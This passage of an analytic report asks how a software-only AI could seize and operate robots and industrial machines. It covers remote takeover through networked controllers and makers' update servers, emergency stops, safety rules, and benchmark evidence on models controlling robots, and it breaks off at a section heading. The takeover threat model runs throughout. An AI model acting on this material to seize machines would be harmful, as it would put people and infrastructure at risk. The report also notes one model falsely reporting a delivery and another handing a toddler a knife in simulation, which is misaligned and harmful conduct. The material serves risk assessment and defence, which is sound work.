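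Much of the difficulty is the labour required, and an AI may have plenty of that. Attacking one plant with Stuxnet took a great deal of skilled work. If an AI can run thousands of copies of itself and each can study a different site, the differences between sites will slow it far less than they slow a team of human hackers. Keeping machines disconnected is a better defence, because an AI can't reach a machine that has no cable or radio link unless a person carries its code in, as somebody apparently did for Stuxnet.

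Age can protect a controller, since an old one may be too obscure to be worth an attacker's time and may have no network socket. But NIST warns that many older systems lack encryption, error logs or password protection, and that some run operating systems whose makers no longer supply security fixes. Even when a fix exists, the owner has to test it and may have to schedule a shutdown days or weeks ahead to install it.

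Machines are also becoming more connected. Plants used to run specialised equipment on isolated networks. Owners now want to see production figures on office computers and let engineers log in from home, so they have adopted standard networking technology, which NIST says leaves "significantly less isolation" from the outside world. Engineers also traditionally kept the safety systems that shut a plant down in an emergency physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some newer designs let the two communicate.

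Cloud management goes further, because it controls many sites from one point. If a fleet operator can send a new route to every carrier from one screen, an intruder with access to that system could do the same. Sabouri notes that Unitree robots were found in 2025 to keep a constant connection to the maker's servers, possibly without the operator's knowledge. If AGIBOT, the other leading maker, can also update its robots remotely, an AI that controlled these two companies' update systems could reach most of the world's new humanoids.

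Makers also use remote updates to fix security flaws, and Unitree promised to deliver its 2025 fixes that way. Few attackers can reach a robot that never connects to anything, but it keeps every flaw it shipped with. Connecting the robot lets it receive fixes, but its security then depends on how well the maker protects its own servers.

### Emergency stops and other physical limits

Factories use hardware as well as software to stop machines. The red emergency-stop button on a robot cell typically opens an electrical circuit, causing relays to cut power to the motors. If engineers have wired this circuit separately from the robot's ordinary program, as they should, the program can't override it. A person then has to release the button by hand, so an intruder who had taken over the program could stop the robot remotely but couldn't release a button that somebody had pressed.

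Safety-rated controllers do a similar job automatically. They are separate from the normal controls, or at least from the normal program, and take signals from gates, light beams and speed sensors. Many do each calculation twice and stop the machine if the answers differ. Chemical plants and refineries have larger versions, which NIST calls safety instrumented systems. These bring the process to a safe state when a pressure or temperature crosses a threshold. In 2017 intruders got into a system of this kind at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, though its controllers responded by shutting the plant down.

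The simplest defence is a local power switch, which a technician can turn off and padlock. This stops any machine that runs from a cable. A battery-powered robot will keep going until its battery runs out, which for most humanoids takes no more than a few hours.

All of these work best on a machine that is safe when it stops. When a factory arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place. A quadruped has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second, according to Sabouri, and balancing on two legs is even harder, so a quadruped or humanoid may fall over when it loses power. A drone falls. Buttons and switches also need somebody nearby to use them, and a factory with no staff may have nobody there. A stop button can protect people from a moving arm, but it doesn't address the risk of an arm moving normally while making the wrong thing.

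### What the rules require

ISO revised ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, in 2025. It published the first part, which covers the robots themselves, on 5 February (ISO, 2025). *Updated ISO 10218* (2025), from A3, an American trade association that helped write the standard, calls this the first major revision since 2011. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, the old version required only a few safety functions, while the new one requires more than 20 and adds cybersecurity requirements.

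One clause bears directly on remote takeover. IDEC, which makes emergency-stop switches, lists it as "Local control, remote control, and single point-of-control". A single point of control is meant to ensure that once a technician has taken charge of a robot at its handheld controller, nobody else can start it from another location.

ISO's *Robotics* (2025) covers only a small part of the world's robots. It excludes military, police, medical, airborne and household robots, and service robots in places open to the public. It therefore leaves out the vacuum cleaners and drones that make up nearly all of the world's robot production, and mainly covers factory arms, which are also the easiest robots to stop.

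European law goes further, but much of it has yet to take effect. The EU's Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, applies from 20 January 2027. According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, the regulation covers software, autonomous systems, cybersecurity and AI as well as mechanical hazards. Manufacturers will have to design each machine so that tampering with its software or connecting another device doesn't make it dangerous.

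In January 2026 CECIMO's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026) urged the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity requirements to December 2027 so that manufacturers could prepare for them and the Cyber Resilience Act together. The main duties of that act, the EU's security law for products that contain software, start in the same month. EUROGIP, writing in August, still gave January 2027 as the regulation's starting date and mentioned no exception for cybersecurity.

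The AI rules for machinery will take longer. The EU will apply its requirements for high-risk AI in machines through the Machinery Regulation instead of its general AI law, under a regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026. These requirements cover AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people near a robot. The Commission has until 2 August 2028 to add them to the Machinery Regulation. The basic health and safety requirements apply in the meantime, but makers don't yet have harmonised standards under the Machinery Regulation that explain what those requirements mean for AI.

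Most of the new requirements apply to a machine when it first goes on sale or into service. A controller that a factory installs in December 2026 doesn't legally have to meet them, and if it lasts 15 years, it will still be running in 2041.

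## How a general-purpose model operates a robot

General-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, are large models trained mainly on text, images and code. They have become much better at operating robots since 2025, and can now set up an unfamiliar robot in minutes. They still struggle with fast or precise movements, and do best when a separate controller handles those.

### The control loop

A robot runs the same kind of loop as the controller of a chemical tank, but the steps between sensing and acting are much harder. Suppose an arm has to put a mug on a shelf:

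1. Cameras photograph the scene, and sensors in the joints report how far each one has turned. Some grippers also measure force.
2. Software interprets the readings: which object is the mug, how far away it is, and which way the handle points.
3. It plans a sequence of movements, such as reaching, gripping, lifting and letting go, along a path that avoids the lamp.
4. It sends a command for the next small movement. The command often gives a target position for the gripper, and a standard calculation called inverse kinematics works out the joint angles that would put the gripper there.
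5. New images and readings come in. If the mug has slipped, the software changes the plan, and the loop starts again.

A scripted factory arm mostly skips steps 2 and 3, because a technician did them in advance. A general-purpose model can in principle do both as it works, for any object or room.

### Slow models and fast controllers

Large models respond too slowly to run this whole loop for a robot that has to keep its balance. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave a dozen models control of a range of robots, mostly simulated. They estimated that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time would take about 83 commands a second. Models that answered without reasoning managed 0.2 to 0.4, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. At high reasoning settings, recent Claude models typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn, far too long to keep a robot that has tripped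 from falling.

Engineers usually split the work of operating a robot. A large model interprets the scene and plans, while a small neural network or an ordinary control program runs at a higher rate to control the movements. In Figure AI's Helix system, a typical example, the large model has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) and the fast controller has 80 million, according to *Leap-VLA* (2026).

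| What is running | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, reasoning at length | One command every 15–60 seconds | Berman and colleagues |
| Large models without reasoning | 0.2–0.4 commands a second | Berman and colleagues |
| Helix's slow model | 7–9 updates a second | *Leap-VLA* |
| Helix's fast controller | 200 updates a second | *Leap-VLA* |

The slow model in Helix passes the fast one a single list of numbers that encodes how it interprets the scene and the task. *Fast-in-Slow* (2025) describes such a pair, in which the slow part's output guides the fast part for several time steps. At each step, the fast part combines that output with the newest camera image, so the robot can react to a slipping mug even though its instructions are slightly out of date. *Guide, Think, Act* (2026) explains that if the large model had to redo its reasoning at every step, feedback would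 arrive late and the robot's movements would become unstable.

This split helps a software-only AI because the fast controller is small enough to run on the robot itself, and many robots come with one installed. An AI that took over a Unitree quadruped, for example, would also get its walking software and would only need to tell the robot where to go.

A model's speed matters less when it controls an arm bolted to a table, because the arm won't fall over while it waits for the next command. Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands when a model controlled a legged robot's joints, but let the simulator run when the model controlled an arm.

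A large model can hand off the fast part of the control loop in two main ways. It can write a control program or direct a robot foundation model.

### Writing the control program

A model can take as long as it needs to write a control program, because the finished program runs at full speed. The model runs the program, reads the error messages and sensor logs, fixes the mistakes and tries again. This is close to ordinary software work, which current models do very well.

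General-purpose models still rely heavily on components that people have built for them. *CaP-X* (2026) tested 12 models that wrote programs for robot arms. The models did worse the fewer human-written, high-level functions they had for seeing and moving.

A program written in advance also handles unexpected events poorly, so it helps to leave the movement to code but have the model choose each motion as the task proceeds. In *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one model wrote a set of tools, each of which carries out a complete motion such as picking up an object and placing it somewhere else. A second model then used the tools on five simulated tasks, including pouring, stacking blocks and folding clothes. It succeeded in 12 of 50 attempts when it wrote a single program that called the tools, and in 28 of 50 when it looked at the scene after each motion and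 chose the next tool itself.

### Project Fetch

Anthropic has run the same robot experiment twice, publishing the second result ten months after the first run, which makes the experiment a useful measure of how quickly models are improving. The first run, *Project Fetch* (2025), took place in August 2025. Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers and engineers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. One team could use Claude Opus 4.1, then Anthropic's best model, and the other had only the internet. Each team had a day to make a robot dog, a Unitree Go2, fetch a beach ball.

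The day had three stages. The teams first steered the robot with the manufacturer's controller to learn how it handled. They then had to connect their own computers to the robot, get data from its video camera and lidar (a laser sensor that measures distances), and write a program to steer it. Finally, they had to write a program that would find and fetch the ball without anyone steering.

The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, and the other team completed six. The team with Claude took about half as long on the tasks that both completed. Its biggest advantage was in connecting to the robot. There are several ways to do this, and some of the advice online is wrong. The team without Claude believed some of the wrong advice, gave up on the easiest method, and made no progress until the organisers gave them a hint. They didn't get the lidar working until nearly the end of the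 day.

Claude didn't help with everything. The team without it was quicker to write a steering program and to track the robot's position. However, that program showed the operator only occasional still images, while the other team's showed live video. The team with Claude wrote about nine times as much code, some of it for side projects. That team also told its robot to walk at one metre a second for five seconds when the other team's table was less than five metres away, and an organiser had to grab the robot. By the end of the day, its robot could find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but couldn't bring it back.

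This experiment was very small, and all the participants used Claude daily at work, so it can't show how much AI would help people in general. It did give Anthropic a baseline. The company had also tested whether Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, and the model got stuck on connecting to the robot.

The second phase of *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) gave the job to Claude Opus 4.7 without a human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the first prompt, approved the model's commands and told it when to start the next task. The researchers left out the handheld controller and ran the remaining tasks three times. Anthropic published the results in June 2026.

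| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five tasks compared | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 was about 19 times as fast as the team that had the older Claude and 38 times as fast as the team without Claude. Much of its code worked the first time. It needed a tenth as much code as the team with Claude, which was about the same amount as the team without Claude had written.

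The model still failed to bring back the ball. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but couldn't control the ball well enough to get it there. People using the handheld controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where each nudge sent the ball and adjusting the next one. A researcher with more robotics experience showed that the robot could also do it autonomously, by writing a program that worked. Ilie and colleagues think current Claude models could very likely do the same with more time and better supporting software.

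The robot could already walk, so none of the tasks required Opus 4.7 to work out how to move a leg. But they did require it to connect to an unfamiliar machine, a step that took people hours in 2025 and that Opus 4.1 could not complete. An AI that used many kinds of machine would have to do this repeatedly. It now seems to take minutes, at least for a popular robot with a cable already plugged in.

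### Directing a robot foundation model

A robot foundation model is a neural network, trained on broad data, that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. Developers usually tune it afterwards for particular tasks. Most developers start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, so it can recognise a mug before it learns to control a robot arm. They have three main sources of data for teaching it movement.

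The most direct source of training data is teleoperation. A person guides a robot through a task many times while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the network until it can predict the operator's next movements from the images. These examples are realistic, but each hour of data takes a person roughly an hour to produce, which is why data-collection centres buy so many humanoids.

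Training in simulation is much cheaper than training on real robots, because a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once, faster than real time, and none of them breaks. The network can copy recorded examples or learn by trial and error, with a score that rewards success. Developers vary the friction, weights and lighting so that the network doesn't depend on the quirks of one simulator. Simulated training works well for walking but less well for handling objects, because it is hard to simulate exactly how things slip, bend and press against each other.

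Video is the most plentiful source of training data. Millions of clips show people cooking, repairing things and packing boxes, and a network can learn from them how objects move and in what order people do things. But a video doesn't record how hard the person gripped or which motor commands would make a robot do the same, so developers tend to use video for early training and then tune the network on a smaller amount of data from real robots.

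A general-purpose model can direct a robot foundation model by giving it short instructions, such as "pick up the red mug", and checking the result. It can also supervise more closely by reviewing movements before the robot makes them. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), the robot foundation model π0.5 proposed 50 small movements at a time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reviewed each proposal and either let the robot carry out the first few movements or replaced them with its own. About 86% of the movements the robot made came from π0.5.

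Close supervision by a general-purpose model can make a robot foundation model perform worse. Berman and colleagues tested this on simulated kitchen tasks, such as putting a plate on a stove. When general-purpose models moved the arm themselves, they completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks. They did far better with MolmoAct, a robot foundation model, but every one of them did worse than MolmoAct alone. Claude Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the study, often overrode MolmoAct's suggestions when they would have worked.

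The result was different on three new tasks that MolmoAct could never complete alone. Several of the newer models completed them some of the time, and Mythos Preview did best. An AI that had taken over other people's robots would often try to use them for tasks they weren't trained to do, so these three tasks are probably the better guide to how well it would perform. Berman and colleagues also warn that testing a model on its own will understate what it can do with a good controller.

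### Finding the way around

In October 2025, large models were not good at planning a route or keeping track of position, even though neither requires fast reactions. *Butter-Bench*, a study from Andon Labs (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), put models in charge of a small wheeled robot that handled the details of driving by itself. The model chose among simple actions such as turning, driving to a point on a map, taking a photo and messaging someone.

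The researchers tested the whole job, "pass the butter", and five parts of it, with five attempts at each. For the five parts, the robot had to find delivered packages, work out which bag held butter, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, wait for that person to take it, and plan a long route in short stages. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 40% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.1 with 37% and GPT-5 with 30%. Three people who steered the robot with the same tools averaged 95%, even though they didn't know the tasks or the layout beforehand.

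No model detected that the person had moved. Grok 4 reported that the butter had arrived, then drove the robot to its charger six seconds later. Opus 4.1 turned too far while trying to get a better view of a bag, overcorrected and got lost. Models also drove the robot off the edge of some stairs after moving closer to photograph them.

These models are now more than a year old, and there seem to be no published Butter-Bench scores for their successors. Other tests suggest that newer models are better at navigation but still unreliable. In a 2026 study, Berman and colleagues asked models to walk a real Unitree Go2 robot once around an office corridor, and all of them failed. They missed turnings, or proceeded as if the robot had gone round a corner when it hadn't. Grok 4.1 Fast detected its target's reflection in a glass door and sent the robot charging at the door. In simulation, every model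 did better when it was told which way the robot was facing.

In *Project Pilot*, a more recent study by Anthropic and Andon Labs, models wrote programs for a drone that had to find a particular person in an office and follow them. Andon Labs split the job into five parts and compared the models' programs for each part with one that its own staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the staff's program on four parts in its best runs and on three parts on average. It followed a person more closely than the staff's program did. But it couldn't build an accurate map of the office from video, and it flew the real drone into a wall it had mistaken for a doorway.

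### Driving the robot directly

A general-purpose model that sent every movement command itself was close to useless until September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes how an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and on the fifth try it painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge. The model uses camera images to choose where the gripper should go next, and ordinary software calculates the joint angles.

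In a test on real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20, according to Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). The block task took two and a half minutes on average, while a person needs a few seconds. Ge and colleagues cut the time to about a minute on a different robot by giving the model ready-made motions to call. With these motions, it also served hot dogs in ten of ten attempts and folded clothes in eight of ten.

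GPT-6 Astra does very well when a task depends on remembering earlier events and speed doesn't matter. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026), it completed 92% of 800 simulated episodes, and the simulator paused while the model was thinking. An earlier human score was slightly lower, at 90.5%, but the people used different controls.

The broadest test so far, *Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is also in simulation. It gave eight models 456 hard tasks on many kinds of robot. The models could move the robot directly, write a program or train a new controller. GPT-6 Astra completed 34% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 25% and Gemini 4 Argon 24%. The scores would have been higher on an ordinary mix of tasks, because the researchers removed many that a weaker model could already do.

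The researchers then looked at why GPT-6 Astra failed. On the 391 tasks where it was possible, they also gave the model full access to the simulator, including the exact position of every object and unlimited restarts. Its success rate rose from 30% to 77%. In separate runs that started from 28%, exact positions alone raised the rate to 45% and unlimited restarts alone raised it to 53%. So the model's approach was often roughly right, but it needed several tries to succeed, and a real robot can't start over after dropping a glass.

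Losing this help affected precise steps most. Across all eight models, the failure rate for assembling parts was 34% with full access and 80% without it. In one attempt, Opus 5.5 held the front guard of a fan more than 36 degrees out of line, although the guard had to be within 5 degrees to fit. The model then pushed harder, which moved the whole fan.

The models' slowness was a smaller obstacle than the delays alone would suggest, because they found ways around it. When the simulator kept running while they thought, they nearly always wrote a program to control the robot. GPT-6 Astra completed 17 of 54 tasks under this condition, compared with 23 when the simulator waited. In a football match between humanoids, models that had a graphics processor and training software mostly used them to train a new controller by trial and error. Four of the 20 attempts with these tools won, and none of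 the 20 without them did, because those models had to write the walking movements by hand.

### Would an AI that could do all remote work be able to operate robots?

There is a general argument that these weaknesses won't last. People already fly drones, operate cranes and perform surgery using a screen and controls, so operating a machine can be remote work. An AI that could do everything a remote worker can do could therefore operate machines too.

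In that form, the argument is true almost by definition, but it is more interesting if "remote work" means desk work such as programming, accounting and engineering. An AI that could do all of this would need to learn on the job, think about objects in space and predict how physical systems behave. A person with these abilities can learn to drive an excavator, and the AI should be able to as well, given the controls and some practice.

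The best evidence that software limits what these robots can do is that people do much better than models with the same equipment. In Butter-Bench, people outperformed models using the same robot and the same set of actions. When Ge and colleagues let a person choose where a simulated robot should pinch and drop a shirt, the person succeeded in 4 of 5 attempts, while four models with the same folding tool succeeded in 3 of 20. In both cases the robot was good enough for the job, so better software could close the gap without new hardware. Whether today's robot hands are good enough for most manual work is disputed. Models have also become better at operating robots without much special effort. Ilie and colleagues attribute the gains in Project Fetch to general progress, not to an attempt to make Claude better at robotics.

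The main evidence against it is that skill at desk work has not carried over evenly to physical tasks. The models that can't fit a puzzle piece into its slot are excellent programmers. Fine movement may depend on skills that desk work hardly exercises, such as feeling when a part is about to jam and easing off in time. These models learn mostly from text, which is a poor substitute for practice.

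An AI could try to get the practice for itself by building a simulation of the workplace and training a controller there, with as many restarts as it needed. Huxiu describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra already did some of this, turning recordings of a real robot into a working simulation, including the camera positions and the physical properties of the objects. But simulators are least accurate about contact between objects, which matters most when fitting parts together. The AI would probably have to finish its training on real robots, where mistakes break things. With a thousand robots, though, it could gather a thousand hours of practice every hour and copy the result to all of them.

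The argument seems right about most machines but too optimistic about how soon it will apply to delicate handwork. An AI that could do all desk work would probably learn to run cranes, drones and warehouse carriers quickly, because these either need little dexterity or already have good controllers. It would probably take much longer to learn to thread a cable through a cramped cabinet, and it would need robots to practise on.

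## What robots can do reliably

An AI that relied on robots would need them to do ordinary work thousands of times with little help. Few robots can do this, though many can do something impressive once in a demonstration. The best robots move around and pick up boxes very dependably, but they are poor at assembly, work in cramped spaces, and most manual tasks that their makers haven't trained them to do.

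### Epoch AI's grades

Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for Epoch AI, assessed robots on 14 tasks in industry, homes and navigation. They considered only autonomous robots, which rules out most factory arms. For each task, they assessed the best-performing robot of any shape. They gave the task one of five grades based on how often the robot succeeded, how its speed compared with a person's, what it cost, and whether it could handle new objects and places.

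| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, to the standard the trade requires | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do it in the real world, but only in a few places or under restrictions | Delivering food; carrying a person through a large building |
| Validated in lab | Most of the necessary skills work fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
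| Significant limits in lab | Separate skills work, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting keys and other small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did best at navigation because small errors matter less there. A robot can be 10 cm off course when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. Thousands of driverless trucks already haul ore at remote mines. Underwater robots have inspected pipes and cables commercially for years, and Rivière and Denain infer from this that their reliability is well above 99%.

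Warehouse picking is the only kind of handling to reach the top grade. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage pods at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people do. Roboticists interviewed by Rivière and Denain estimated that such systems are more than 99% reliable, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan still calls for a person when it can't handle an item, and an employee has to bring Stretch to the right container.

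Package sorting rates a grade or two lower. In an hour-long unedited video, a Figure humanoid sorted more than 95% of packages correctly, at about a quarter of a human worker's speed. It turned boxes to expose their barcodes and flattened plastic packages so a scanner could read them. But Rivière and Denain knew of no real warehouse that used it.

How reliably robots can plug in cables depends heavily on how easy the socket is to reach. One laboratory system inserted four types of rigid connector without a failure, taking 27 seconds each time. The battery maker CATL reports that humanoid robots plug flexible cables into battery packs at human speed with 99% reliability. But no robot had attempted to wire up a PC, where the cables have to go through narrow gaps that are hard to see into. Furniture assembly was even further behind. In the best attempt, a robot at Berkeley held planks in place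 while a person did all the screwing, and the robot could handle only one kind of plank.

### Why transfer is the main limit

Rivière and Denain conclude that the main obstacle to wider use is poor transfer, meaning that robots struggle with objects, places or tasks outside their training. Speed matters less. Robots typically take three to ten times as long as a person, but a robot that works 20 hours a day can make up much of the difference, and some tasks, such as laundry, aren't urgent.

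A model tuned on recordings of one task may work well with the objects in those recordings but fail with others. Pete Florence, head of the robotics company Generalist, gave Understanding AI (2026) the hypothetical example of a robot that has learned to put a lunchbox into a backpack with a zip and then gets a backpack with buckles.

Robots that must be trained on each new object can still be useful where the surroundings change slowly. In May 2026, Understanding AI's reporter watched a Galbot robot in a pharmaceutical warehouse take boxes off a shelf and drop them into a chute, at about 40 seconds per box. Galbot had to train the robot on every new product, which the company said took five minutes. That is practical in a warehouse, but not on a building site, where almost everything changes from day to day. Conventional automation also already handles most of the tasks that would justify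 a large training effort.

Poor transfer would hamper an AI that had taken over other people's robots more than it hampers the owners, who chose tasks that suited their robots. But transfer is improving quickly. In September 2026 Figure published results for Helix 2.5, a newer version of its control system, in 30 homes that its robots had never seen. The robots completed 56% of trials of tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, with no credit for partly finished tasks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. Even with that dataset, the robots failed nearly half the time at chores that most adults can do in a stranger's house without instructions.

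### Holson's challenges

A set of informal contests shows that robots are gaining manual skills quickly, but that these skills are still far from dependable. In September 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that he thought would require new techniques. They included going through a self-closing door, turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. To win a medal, a general-purpose robot had to do the task autonomously in an uncut video, taking no more than ten times as long as Holson did.

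Physical Intelligence completed most of Benjie Holson's tasks in just over three months. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes ten successes, or eleven counting an orange that the robot peeled with a metal tool, which was against the rules. Holson wrote in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*, the sequel to his first post, that robots had reached this point about 15 months sooner than he expected. He had once thought home robots were 15 years away, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

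The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. That was enough for a medal because Holson's rules require only one good video. Each task also needed its own training, with less than nine hours of recordings for most tasks. For the sock task, Physical Intelligence used 176 successful examples, about eight hours of data. Broad training on robots beforehand mattered even more, since an ordinary vision-language model that the company tuned on the same tasks didn't succeed at any of them.

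Holson announced a harder set of tasks in January 2026. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting a cover on a duvet, finding page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and getting into a car and fastening the seat belt. Around the start of September, Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of them, and there seems to have been none since.

Bed-making is probably the closest to being achieved. Tao's *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) reported that robots made beds at a contest in Beijing in August. Figure's robots made beds in unfamiliar homes a month later. Holson's medal for bed-making requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows, and nobody appears to have claimed it. Hammering looks much further off. Nature's *'Robot Olympics' reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reported that humanoids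 broke sprint records in August but struggled to hammer nails. In *HandsOn* (2026), a simulated test of dexterity, GPT-6 failed all ten attempts to hammer a nail and succeeded in 29 of 660 attempts across all tasks.

Robots may soon need far less training for each new task. On 20 August 2026 Generalist announced a model that can complete a new task after one human demonstration. About a week later the startup Skild AI announced that its model S1 can learn a task up to ten minutes long from a single video. This would make it far easier to put captured robots to new uses, especially if a suitable video was already on the internet. But these announcements show only how little data a robot needs to learn a task, and a robot that learns from one video might still fail half the time.

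### Results in simulation

Most standard tests of robot skill take place in simulators. Real robots are expensive to test, partly because somebody has to put everything back after each attempt, as *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* gives very different results for two of these tests.

RLBench consists of short tasks such as picking up or stacking objects. The best method succeeded 89.4% of the time on a standard set of 18 tasks, up from about 48% in 2022. BEHAVIOR-1K has much longer household tasks, in which a two-armed robot on wheels must move between rooms and handle several objects. The winner of the 2025 contest fully completed the task in 12.4% of its attempts, and scored 26% with partial credit for the goals it met.

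The BEHAVIOR tasks were tested in simulated houses with a simulated robot that wasn't a humanoid in the usual sense. The AI Index's own summary wrongly calls them "real household tasks", and the error spread. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) presented the result as a finding about humanoids.

The 12.4% figure is also out of date. Stanford's *2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge* (2026) doubled the number of tasks to 100 and gave robots less time to finish them. The runner-up still completed 41.2% of its attempts, according to *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026). *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, reports that another system completed 45.4% on the public version of the test.

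The success rate more than tripled in a year, but entrants could train on 200 human demonstrations of every task, and the contest varied only the layout. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a robot would do at a task it had never practised.

Robot programs succeed much less often on longer tasks, even when they come from the same developer. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026) describes a program that won RoboEval, a contest on simulated tasks, with 99.3% success. In the same month, Larchenko's team came ninth with 27.3% in the BEHAVIOR contest, which has longer tasks.

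In *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026) also tested a general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra. They let it practise in the simulator on tasks that their trained robot model did badly. Astra could save the scene before a difficult step, try the step, compare its movements with a human demonstration and try again. It then wrote instructions for later copies of itself. On the 14 tasks the team chose for it, Astra averaged 64% with partial credit, against 11% for the trained model. It was also about 17 times slower than real time and cost tens of dollars per attempt, and the simulation paused while it was thinking.

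### Small errors in long jobs

Long tasks are hard mainly because errors accumulate. If a robot has to get all *n* steps of a job right, and each step succeeds with probability *p* regardless of the others, the chance of finishing is *p*ⁿ. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time would finish a 100-step job only about 37% of the time.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
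|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that rarely fails at any single step can still be useless for a long job, because the chance of a failure grows with each step. To do ten times as many steps with the same chance of finishing the job, it has to make about a tenth as many errors per step.

Errors accumulate like this only when one step depends on another. A robot from the company DYNA folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate, according to Rivière and Denain. That implies about five badly folded napkins, which did no harm to the rest. Much factory work is similar, since an inspector can throw out a bad part. Assembling a machine is different, because one loose connector may stop it from working.

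The calculation also assumes that the robot never fixes a mistake, so it underestimates the success rate of robots that can. If a robot notices and repairs a share *c* of its failures, the chance of an unrepaired failure at each step falls from 1 − *p* to (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If it succeeds at 99% of steps on the first try and repairs 90% of its failures, one step in 1,000 ends in an unrepaired failure, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%.

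Real robots have started to recover in this way. The Shanghai team had one make pour-over coffee, a task of about four minutes. When it fumbled one of the steps with the filter, trying again worked in 14 of 100 trials. Adding a small network that took account of what had just happened raised that to 94. At another step, the network raised it from 8 to 82. The low rates for simple retries show that a robot that repeats the same movement will usually repeat the same mistake. In a 100-step job where each step succeeded on the first try 99% of the time, raising the repair rate from 14% to 94% would raise the chance of finishing from 42% to 94%.

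The robot has to notice the failure first. Larchenko and colleagues' tools gave Astra no reading of contact or force, so it had to judge from images and finger positions whether it was holding something. Anthropic reports that newer models are better at recognising when a proposed movement will fail, but general-purpose models can still badly misjudge what is around them. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude models behaved well in written scenarios but often failed to understand the same situations when they controlled a simulated robot. In one scenario, designed to provoke failures, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

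Robots also get little practice at recovering from mistakes. A single failed grasp ended many of Larchenko and colleagues' attempts, and their training demonstrations contained almost no recoveries. Astra solved every short recovery exercise they gave it. But when they had another model watch the robot and call in Astra after repeated failures, they found no improvement they could attribute to Astra's help. In the task of attaching a camera to a tripod, for instance, Astra handed control back to a robot model that couldn't do the precise step. In 2025, the same team, competing as Robot Learning Collective, had found that the tasks its robot never completed usually contained one very precise step.

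Some errors can't be undone. A robot that drops a spoon can pick it up and continue, but a dropped egg is lost. Correcting an error can also cause problems later. For example, the robot might pick a part up again at an angle that keeps it from fitting into the next slot.

For now, companies often have people handle the remaining errors. A firm that uses Physical Intelligence's models to pack orders saw its success rate rise with each new version, but it still has a team that steps in remotely. A software-only AI could in principle take over that team's work.

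### Heat, batteries and wear

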